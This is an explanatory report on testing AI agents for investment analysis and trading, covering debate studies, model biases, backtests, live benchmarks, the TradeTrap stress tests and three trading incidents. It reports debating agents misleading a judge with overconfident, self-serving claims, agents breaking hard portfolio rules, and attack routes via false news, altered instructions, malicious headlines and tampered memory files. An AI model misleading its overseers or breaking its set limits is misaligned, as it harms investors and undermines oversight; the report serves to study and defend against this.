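Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested how discussion between agents affects their answers to general questions with known answers. They formed groups of three agents from different mixtures of GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. They tested ten mixtures on three sets of questions, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations, including all ten on common sense. The largest drop was 12 points, from 40% to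 28%, and the largest gain was 5.6 points. Many of the smaller changes are within the range of chance.

The agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. In case the agents were just being agreeable, Wynn and colleagues added an instruction that rewarded only correct answers, but it did not significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong.

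These were small models, already dated by 2026, and nobody had told them to take opposing sides. Chen and colleagues tested designs closer to a bull and bear debate, on the task of finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers. In the competitive version, two agents take opposite positions and try to persuade a judge. In the consensus version they look for agreement. In a collaborative version of the researchers' own, they add evidence the other has missed and concede points that are correct. The scores below are F2 scores, where

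F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and R is the share of all errors that the system catches. R counts for more because a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. The figures are averages over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Set-up | F2 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama alone | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
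| Consensus debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Competitive debate was much worse than no debate. A debate between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored 25 in a single run, while the two models scored 74 and 82 alone. In the transcripts, debaters misread the task in their own favour and made overconfident claims, which misled the judge. Changing the judge moved the competitive score by about 23 points but barely affected the collaborative score.

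Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the debaters' incentives. A message should move a judge only as far as it is more likely under one answer than the other:

likelihood ratio = P(message | bad investment) / P(message | good investment)

An agent told to write a bear case will write one about any company. If it produces a fluent warning about "margin pressure" for 90% of bad investments and 90% of good ones, the ratio of those rates is 1, and the judge should give the warning no weight. A cancelled contract that the judge can look up deserves more weight, because the agent would have no such contract to cite for most good investments. The model shows that competition alone does not guarantee improvement, but Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which competitive debate helped the judge.

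The collaborative version gained 2.6 points over the better single model for this pair, so debate can help a little if the rules suit the task. With a much weaker partner, it scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Its most useful feature for finance is a rule that debaters must quote their evidence, which code then checks for an exact match with the source. A bull and bear template could require the same, but each quotation would need to include the column heading and date, because a bare "$0.80" would match the table in the running example without showing what the figure refers to.

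None of these experiments shows whether debate improves investment returns, and answering quiz questions with known answers is an easier test than valuing a share whose true value nobody knows. Still, a bull and bear debate should not count as a check on the facts. It may help set out the arguments if something else has already checked the figures both sides use.

### Built-in preferences

A verdict can lean one way even when every figure is right, because the model may favour certain companies or strategies before it reads any evidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models on 427 large US shares. Another model invented the evidence. Each item described a fictional event that would move the share by exactly 5%, and each model saw as many reasons to buy as to sell. It had to choose one or the other, ten times per share, with the evidence in a new order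 each time. The preference score for a share is

π = |N(buy) − N(sell)| / 10

The score runs from 0, for a model that buys five times and sells five times, to 1, for a model that makes the same choice all ten times. Choosing at random would average about 0.25, since ten random choices rarely split evenly. Industry averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 0.63 to 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.34 to 0.48 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not far above chance. The strength of the preference depended much more on the model than on the industry.

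Lee and colleagues also report that most models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest. These scores are limited evidence of a preference because they ignore direction. Nine buys and one sell give 0.8, and so do one buy and nine sells. The model is more consistent about large companies, but that could mean it consistently sells some of them. A separate test did measure direction. When one side argued that a recent price trend would continue and the other that it would reverse, four of the six models chose reversal significantly more often. In a workflow that starts when a share falls 8%, a model with that preference will tend to treat the fall as a reason to buy.

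The researchers then gave the models more evidence against their preference than for it. The models almost always changed their decision when all the evidence opposed their preference, but did so much less often when some of it supported that preference. In another version, the opposing events would move the share price by 15% and the supporting ones by only 5%, yet most models still changed their decision less than 60% of the time. A bull and bear template always presents evidence on both sides, so it creates the conditions in which these preferences had the most effect.

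The results call for caution because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the evidence was fictional, so no verdict was right or wrong in the way a real one is. Lee and colleagues also point out that their design suits reasoning models poorly, because those models can add up the percentages. But *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) supports the basic finding. It found that seven models consistently favoured particular products, such as Apple shares. Investors who use the same model would share its preferences, even if they wrote different templates.

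Opinions in the source documents can also sway a model. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long analyst reports and found that their verdicts agreed with the analyst's rating significantly more often when the rating was in the text, even if it was fake. Two readers that see the same "strong buy" can therefore share an error, and their agreement may reflect little more than the analyst's opinion. The workflow can remove ratings before the model reads the report. An investor can also test for built-in preferences by rerunning the template with the company's name replaced by "Company A" and checking whether the verdict changes, though the model might still recognise a famous company from its figures.

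### How Bloomberg checks its summaries

Bloomberg has described its checks in several interviews. *Inside the Bloomberg Terminal's AI* (Nihill, 2025) reports that they include entailment checks. An entailment check tests whether a sentence in the summary must be true if the source text is true. In WIRED's *The Bloomberg Terminal Is Getting an AI Makeover, Like It or Not*, chief technology officer Shawn Edwards described a check on whether the source paragraphs fully contain the facts in a summary. He told Observer in July 2026 that other validators test for subtler faults such as inverted sentiment, and that ASKB should never answer from what a model learned in training. Wayne Barlow told A-Team Insight about a check on individual numbers that can trace a figure to a particular bullet point. Users can open the source paragraphs and see the query that retrieved the data.

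These checks are well suited to catching invented facts. The $200 million buyback would fail because no paragraph mentions it, and "management expects margins to recover" would fail because the source contradicts it. Debt of $450,000 should fail if the check compares units as well as digits. The swapped columns are harder to catch because the $0.80 figure is in the table. A check that looks only for the number would pass it, while an entailment check that uses the column headings might reject it. Bloomberg's public descriptions are not detailed enough to show which would happen.

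These checks miss omissions because they test only whether each fact in the summary appears in the source. They can't also require every fact in the source to appear in the summary, since the summary would then be as long as the original, so someone has to decide which missing facts matter. If the search step never fetched the note about the 60% customer, even a perfect comparison with the retrieved paragraphs would not reveal the gap. The checks also miss false balance, because each point has support and only the weighting is wrong.

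Checking a summary against its source does not catch errors in the source. On 7 April 2025, a model could have summarised Reuters' false story about a tariff pause accurately, cited it correctly, and still misled the reader.

After release, Bloomberg also sorts customers' complaints into errors of fact, presentation and relevance, and watches for an increase in errors of fact, Barlow told A-Team Insight. This depends on customers noticing errors, and they can easily overlook a missing fact. Bloomberg regularly tests the models for drift in their answers. Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, told Nihill that the company can test its automatic bond prices by waiting to see what happens. A bull and bear summary can't be tested as clearly, because a share can rise for reasons that appear in neither case.

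In April 2026 A-Team Insight reported that Bloomberg had internal accuracy targets for ASKB but published neither the targets nor the results. Bloomberg does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for ASKB since then. Edwards gave none to Observer in July, and Bloomberg's October release includes none. Bloomberg does publish accuracy figures for some of the data that ASKB uses, comparing estimates from card spending with what companies later report.

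A firm can measure part of this by comparing the figures in a sample of reports with the original filings. The sample needs to be fairly large. Twenty-five reports with 12 figures each give 300 comparisons, and even if all 300 match, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which is enough to produce four or five faulty reports per run. Measuring omissions takes longer, because a person first has to read the filing and list what a good summary should contain.

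### When an error becomes a source

An agent that reads stored notes can reuse a mistake from one run as evidence in later ones. Until October 2026, files attached in ASKB disappeared when the conversation ended. Clients can now keep files such as investment theses and earnings recaps in Bloomberg Drive, share them with colleagues, and have ASKB draw on them in future conversations. If an analyst saves a recap that wrongly gives earnings as $0.80, ASKB can later repeat the figure and cite the recap accurately. AlBarrak's template has the same problem on a smaller scale because it reuses saved financial data until they expire.

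Errors accumulate in a system's notes if nobody removes them. If each quarterly run adds 12 new figures to its notes on a company, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the notes contain at least one wrong figure after four quarters is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38%. Over 40 companies, about 15 sets of notes would contain an error. But the system also has to keep some information, because a weekly check on an investment thesis is pointless without a record of the thesis. Edwards described memory to Observer as a "balancing act" and said that Bloomberg was strict about not keeping certain information.

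Each saved figure should therefore include its period, its unit and a link to the filing, and the next run should fetch the figure from the filing again. The note can still record what the investor concluded and why. Most quarterly reports also print last year's figures next to the new ones, so saved figures can be checked against them. A year after the mistake, the company's table will show $0.60 for the quarter that the notes list as $0.80. Ordinary code can compare the two and flag any difference for a person to review, although by then the investor may have bought and sold on the wrong number.

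## How have AI trading agents performed and failed in tests?

A workflow can get every figure right and still recommend a bad trade, so researchers have tested agents on the trades themselves, nearly always with simulated money. In the most careful tests, the agents picked shares no better than chance. Other tests exposed faults that matter even to a firm that doesn't expect its agent to beat the market, such as agents trading on false records of their own holdings.

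A backtest replays past prices and news and records what the agent would have bought and sold. It costs little to run, and researchers can repeat it with one instruction changed each time, but knowledge of what happened next can leak into the agent's decisions. A live benchmark avoids this by having agents trade as prices arrive, usually through paper trading (simulated trades at real market prices). However, researchers can't rerun a live test under the same conditions, including with newer models. In a stress test, researchers deliberately break something, such as the news feed, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. This shows how far a fault spreads but not how often it occurs.

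### How a backtest lets in the future

A model trained on text up to early 2026 may have learned which shares fell in the 2022 bear market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was only 0.25, which could be due to chance.

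Agents gained little from remembering past markets in Wang's backtests. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs, each with one run that showed real names and dates and one that replaced them with codes. The runs with real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because the agents held more shares rather than because they picked better ones. But *Profit Mirage*, an earlier study that Wang cites, found that backtested returns vanished once the test moved past the period covered by the model's training data. How much memory inflates a backtest probably depends on the agent and the task.

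News can also leak future information into a backtest. If the backtest matches headlines to prices only by date, an agent can trade at New York's 16:00 closing price on a headline published at 16:05. Wang tested a mechanical rule that buys after good company results or forecasts and sells borrowed shares after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when they were matched by the minute and trades were made at the next opening. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for the difference.

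The choice of shares can also introduce hindsight. Wang's backtests use 56 of today's largest US companies. Held in equal amounts, these shares gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. An investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be among the largest six years later.

### Returns with 2026 models

Wang ran 91 backtests of six models, which saw each headline only after its publication time. The agents decided once every five trading days, paid realistic trading costs and could hold up to ten shares. The table gives average returns from the runs with hidden names.

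| | 2 January to 11 November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

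Every model trailed the fund in 2026 and beat it in 2022. Neither result is strong evidence of how skilled the agents were, because they kept about half their money in cash. An investor with half in the fund and half in cash would also have beaten the fund comfortably in 2022, losing about 9%.

To separate skill from this effect, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to the equation

r = α + β₁m + β₂s + β₃g + β₄w + e

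Here r is the agent's return above that of short-term government debt, and m is the same figure for the market. The other three factors are the extra returns on small companies (s), growth companies (g) and recent winners (w). Each β measures how strongly the agent's returns moved with its factor, and e is the unexplained daily variation. Only α, the average return left over, could come from choosing shares well.

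None of the 91 values of α differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error was about 7.2% a year and only an edge of roughly 14% a year would have been significant. The average across all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is stronger evidence that the agents had little skill that the individual tests missed.

Wang also compared the agents' trades with trades in random shares from the same sector on the same days. The agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, while trades chosen without skill would average the 50th. In the 2020 backtests, the agents sold during the crash and bought back late. They held 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

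Removing the headlines, or giving each share another company's headlines, had no measurable effect on returns in Wang's runs with two of the models. Bad headlines also had almost no effect on selling. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had a bad headline, and 31.2% of such holdings when the headlines were hidden. Those shares then beat the market by about 1.1% over the next 20 trading days, so selling them would not have helped.

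*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten agents on large Chinese shares between 2024 and 2026, with names and dates hidden. It also found that exposure to the market and to broad investment styles explained most of the returns.

Wang's results do not show that every trading agent lacks skill. None of the six models was a vendor's flagship, and three had only one hidden-name run per period. The agents relied on public data about very large companies and could not look anything up, so a firm with its own research would be testing a different system.

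### Live tests

StockBench, a benchmark from 2025, limits the memory problem by replaying only the months after a model's cutoff. LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and the Alpha Arena contest, also from 2025, tested models in live markets. Their rankings are now mainly of historical interest because vendors have since replaced the models. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies, even the best models of the time lost money in DeepFund, another live test from 2025.

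*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each model managed simulated accounts trading 17 US shares and six cryptocurrencies. A clock started the agents every four hours, as in a scheduled workflow. In one set-up, the instructions included hard rules, such as a limit on how much of the portfolio could be in one asset, and a program checked whether the agent obeyed them.

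| Model | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Hard-rule pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.8% | 4.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.7% | 5.2% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | +4.4% | 5.7% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.5% | 4.9% | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | +3.1% | 5.2% | 83% |

All five models made money, but the main results compare them with one another, not with holding the same assets, so the gains could have come entirely from a rising market.

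One month is also far too short to measure skill. Standard errors shrink with the square root of time, so Wang's standard error of 7.2% for about a year of trading would be roughly 25% a year for a single month (7.2 × √12). Only an edge of about 50% a year would stand out. Rankings by return in Zhao and colleagues' test were correspondingly unstable, with 19 to 29 cases of two models swapping places in each of four set-ups. Repeating the test would probably change the order again, since *AlphaForgeBench* found that models made very different trades from run to run even with settings meant to remove randomness.

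The pass rates are more useful than the returns because the returns don't show how often an agent broke the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same amount, but GPT-5.4 broke the rules far more often. In many breaches of the limit on a single asset, the agent took the rule into account but miscalculated how large the holding would be after the order, given its existing holding and the change in price. This calculation, too, is better left to ordinary code.

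Zhao and colleagues also replaced the single agent with a manager and several specialists. This raised returns by 2.5 to 3.7 points for three models and cut Qwen3-Max's by 4.4 points, while the largest fall from a peak got worse for all four. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) reports that in Agent Market Arena, another live test, the agent's design explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model did. A model's results in one design therefore don't reliably predict its results in another.

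Agents have done worse with harder products such as options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents' typical returns from trading options were negative in every task. Removing the agent's record of its own portfolio roughly tripled the average largest loss from a peak.

### When one part of the agent fails

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when that record is wrong instead of missing. It divides a trading agent into four parts: the market information the agent receives, the instructions and reasoning that form its strategy, its record of positions and orders, and the tools that execute trades. The experiments disturb the first three parts, one at a time.

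One test compared an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, with a procedural agent, which goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large US companies in a replay of one October's market.

| Disturbance | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | +7.8% | about +1% |
| False news | +5.3% | +5.8% |
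| Altered instructions | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| False entries in the saved trade history | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Wrong current holdings | +9.8% | −61.0% |

The last row shows how a small fault can grow. The software kept showing the adaptive agent that it held none of a certain share, so the agent bought more at each step. The share rose, which made the fault look profitable, but the agent's largest single holding grew from 39% of the portfolio to 63%. The procedural agent kept reading, wrongly, that it owned a share, and kept selling it. Because the simulation allowed sales of borrowed shares, the agent built up a bet against a rising market, with average exposure of about six and a half times its capital.

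With altered instructions, the adaptive agent traded 391 times instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock. In a separate trial with false prices and news, an agent sold everything one day and the next day reasoned as if it still owned some of the shares. Similar errors could occur without tampering if a delayed update from the broker left an agent with an incorrect record of its holdings. The remedy is for code to fetch the holdings from the broker before every order and reject any sale larger than the position. That check would have prevented the 61% loss, provided the broker's figure was right.

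The smaller differences in the table are less certain because the test covered one month, left out fees and the gap between expected and actual prices, and gave one result per setting with no measure of variation between runs. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.8% return under false news as close to its undisturbed result, but their other tables put the undisturbed result at about 1%. They also report no run in which this agent read genuine news, so its apparent resistance to false news is unproven. They do report this comparison for the adaptive agent, which earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. However, genuine news also led it to concentrate its money, with up to 80% in one share.

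### Safeguards missing from published designs

A safeguard outside the model could have limited several of these failures. Wang and Saxena looked for such safeguards in the 15 academic designs mentioned earlier. (Wang probably also ran the 91 backtests, so the two papers are not fully independent.) Two people rated each published design on four aspects of robustness, giving no, partial or full credit on a checklist.

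| Aspect | Designs with partial credit | What none of the designs described |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 5 of 15 | Automatic alarms based on measured market stress |
| Fast reaction | 3 of 15 | A halt that works without waiting for the model |
| Limiting losses | 6 of 15 | Position limits that the model cannot override |
| Recovery | 7 of 15 | A recovery procedure that a crash sets off |

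No design earned full credit on any aspect, and 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit". The ratings are based on papers, which may leave out controls that the running systems have. A language model's ratings of the same designs differed from the human ratings in 53% of cases, so the checklist may also leave more room for judgement than its strict rules suggest.

The released code gives firmer evidence. Seven of the systems have published their code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss (a rule to sell once the price falls to a set level) or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes both a stop-loss and an agent that monitors risk, but its code contains neither. FinMem's code includes a cautious mode, but it is switched off. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so anyone who connects one to a real account has to add the missing limits too. Some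 of the code is risky even without a brokerage account. ContestTrade and FinRobot run model-written code on the user's computer without isolating it, so a malicious headline could lead to harmful code running there. FinMem and FinAgent load saved memory files in a format that can execute code if someone has tampered with the file.

### How delay turns into a loss

Waiting for a model to decide is a risk. Wang and Saxena report that *TradingAgents* took a median of over four minutes to reach a decision across five runs with its fastest settings, so other settings would probably be slower. They argue that such a delay means the agent acts on old prices, stop-losses trigger late and the final price differs from the expected one. They did not measure how much this costs a single investor, but a simple example gives an idea.

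Suppose the investor tells the agent to sell if the share falls to $45, and the price is dropping by 25 cents a minute. At 10:00 the agent reads a price of $45.10 and starts its analysis. The price passes $45 less than half a minute later, but at 10:04 the agent decides to hold because it is still using the $45.10 price. It then reads a price of $44.10, starts a new analysis, and decides to sell at 10:08, when the share is at $43.10. The investor gets $1.90 less per share than intended, or $190 less on 100 shares. At worst, the delay is almost twice the time the agent takes to make a decision, even if it never pauses between decisions.

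A four-minute delay matters much less on a calm day. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so a share that typically moves 2% in a day typically moves about 2% × √(4/390), or 0.2%, in four minutes. That is 9 cents on a $46 share, and the move is about as likely to help the investor as to hurt. Delay is expensive mainly when prices keep moving in one direction, which is also when a stop-loss is most likely to trigger.

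It is less clear that a faster agent would earn more from news. Wang found that the share prices of ten large companies in 2026 moved an average of 0.4% in the direction of earnings and forecast news within the first hour. An agent that traded after that hour made no measurable profit, and one that traded within minutes did no better over the 58 days for which Wang had detailed prices. An ordinary stop order at the broker can carry out a stop-loss without waiting for a model.

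### What carries over to a firm's workflow

The returns in these tests are a poor forecast of what a firm's workflow would earn, because the money was simulated, the test periods were short, and most of the agents used only public information. The right measure for a workflow that only delivers a report is whether people make better decisions with the report than without it, and none of these tests measured that.

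Hardly any of the designs have a person check the model's trades before they are placed. Alpha-GPT 2.0, one of the 15 in the review, has people oversee the search for trading ideas, but it places no orders. A person asked to approve the procedural agent's sales might have noticed that the account no longer held the share, provided the request showed the true holdings. The AllPath deployment ran an agent both with and without human approval, so it offers more direct evidence about the effect of approval than any of these tests.

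The mechanical failures are more likely to recur because they do not depend on the month or the market. A scheduled workflow could be particularly exposed to them if each run starts from the holdings the previous run saved and nobody checks those holdings in between.

Written instructions can make an agent more cautious on average, but they do not replace a hard limit. In a smaller experiment by Wang, a one-line instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average holding of shares by 30 points, and the holding fell in all six comparisons. But agents still broke some written rules in tests by Zhao and colleagues, where pass rates ranged from 61% to 89%.

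A firm can paper trade its own template before giving it any authority, but it would learn little from the profit. Confirming an edge of 5% a year would take about eight years at the precision of Wang's backtests. Counting broken rules, wrong holdings and out-of-date prices is more practical, because a few weeks of scheduled runs may produce enough of these errors to show what needs fixing.

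## What do past trading losses show about human and automatic checks?

Trading errors at two regulated firms, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, show how checks on automated trading performed in practice. Neither error involved a language model, but regulators reconstructed both in enough detail to show what each warning and limit did. A smaller loss in February 2026 involved a language-model agent, whose developer has published an account of the cause.

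### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it planned the routine task of filling small orders from retail customers, including orders for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its order router took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to the exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had to install new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one.

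The missed server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When an order for the new programme reached the eighth server, it therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped once the parent order was filled.

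At about 8:01 a.m., early orders caused Knight's systems to start emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending child orders without end, and senior staff saw large positions building up. Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

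In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Most of Knight's checks covered orders before they reached the router, and none compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A cap on prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The screen staff used to watch positions gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.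 The emails were early and accurate, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC lists several cheap measures that could have prevented the loss, including a second technician to check the installation and a procedure for acting on the emails. These measures depend on someone noticing the fault and understanding it. A hard limit that stopped the router once it had traded more shares than customers had ordered would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Another part of Knight's system had already registered the parent orders as filled, but did not send this information to the router.

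Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it then fixed only that system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, May 2022

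On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. Two UK regulators each described the morning in detail in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large firms.

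A tool for building such baskets of shares was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader meant to order a $58 million basket but entered 58 million as the number of index units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, and the basket came to $444 billion, over 7,000 times the intended size.

The trader checked the total, but it was wrong because a data feed was missing. The software calculated the total by multiplying the number of units by the index price, and without the feed it used a price of −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

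| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides those that allow it. A second pop-up gives a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK". |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts selling. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reach a monitoring screen. |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk report, expecting a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, and finds a negative one of $800 million. |
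| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders. |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk that was covering the alerts. |

The pop-up at 08:56 mixed warnings about soft blocks, which the trader could override, with warnings about hard blocks, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did. The hard blocks applied to any order for a single company's shares above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 of the 349 orders, and those orders were worth $248 billion. Another seven orders, worth $7 billion, failed because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so the FCA counts a total of $255 billion as blocked.

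The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. While it ran, automatic controls suspended another $163 billion of orders. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and the bank lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The design of the pop-up made the warnings easy to miss. It showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft blocks without scrolling. The most useful warning, that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom and showed no amount because of the missing data. But poor layout can't be the whole explanation, because the second pop-up showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended sale and the trader accepted it.

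The monitoring teams did no better. In the first team, the desk that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it phoned colleagues and searched newswires to find out why the market was falling instead of escalating the alerts. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed 20 minutes after the cancellation and followed up four hours later.

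Both regulators conclude that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. A hard limit would probably have worked despite the missing price feed, since the soft block on the basket's total triggered even without a figure. A hard limit should also stop an order whose value it can't calculate.

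Another limit, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, had become too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. On the day, the limit suspended only $2.4 billion of orders.

Within two weeks Citigroup had restored the 5% threshold, cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million, and applied the $4 billion limit on baskets to London. The $4 billion limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A limit on a basket's total value must allow the desk's largest genuine trades, so smaller mistakes need a different check, such as comparing the basket with the client's order.

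The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA treated the failings as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

Lobstar Wilde was a personal experiment by Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI. He built the agent on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, and gave it an account on X and a crypto wallet holding $50,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a crypto token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money, along with a mocking post.

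On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL (the Solana network's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send roughly that much in tokens but sent all 52 million it held.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash traced the error to a crash several hours earlier. A tool call's name had exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected the whole conversation from then on. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away again, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed that everything in the wallet was the new purchase.

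Other accounts give different causes. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* describes an apparent decimal error, in which the agent sent 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Pash's explanation is more detailed, and he could inspect the agent's sessions, but readers have to take his word for it.

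The only relevant safeguard he describes prompts the agent to save important facts before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, and the crash bypassed it. He mentions no approval step or cap on transfers, and nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer once it has gone through.

If Pash is right, the agent needed to subtract its balance before the purchase from its balance after it. With 52.40 million tokens before and 52.45 million after, for example, it would have found that it had bought 50,000. Checking the wallet's true balance would not have been enough, because the agent read the balance correctly and did not try to send more than it held. Under any of the three explanations, a hard limit of, say, $500 per transfer would have stopped the gift and still allowed the agent's usual transfers.

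The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. Pash puts them at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, while Cryptoast reports that they were worth $250,000 at the time of the transfer and over $440,000 after the price rose. These figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, which assumes that all 52 million could be sold at that price. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, or 16% of the $250,000 value, probably because there were too few buyers.

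A slower sale might have raised more. Pash lost only a windfall, since the tokens had cost him nothing. The publicity also increased trading in the token, which paid fees to the agent's wallet. According to Pash, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

### Warnings compared with hard limits

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Fill 212 customer orders | Sell $58 million of shares | Send about $300 of tokens |
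| Actual | Over 4 million trades | $1.4 billion of shares sold | About 52 million tokens sent |
| Warnings to people | 97 emails before the market opened | 711 warnings to the trader, 284 alerts to a monitoring desk | None described |
| Hard limits | None that stopped the router | Cancelled $248 billion of orders | None described |
| Time until someone stopped it | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes | Nobody could |
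| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million | About $40,000 at the price the recipient got |

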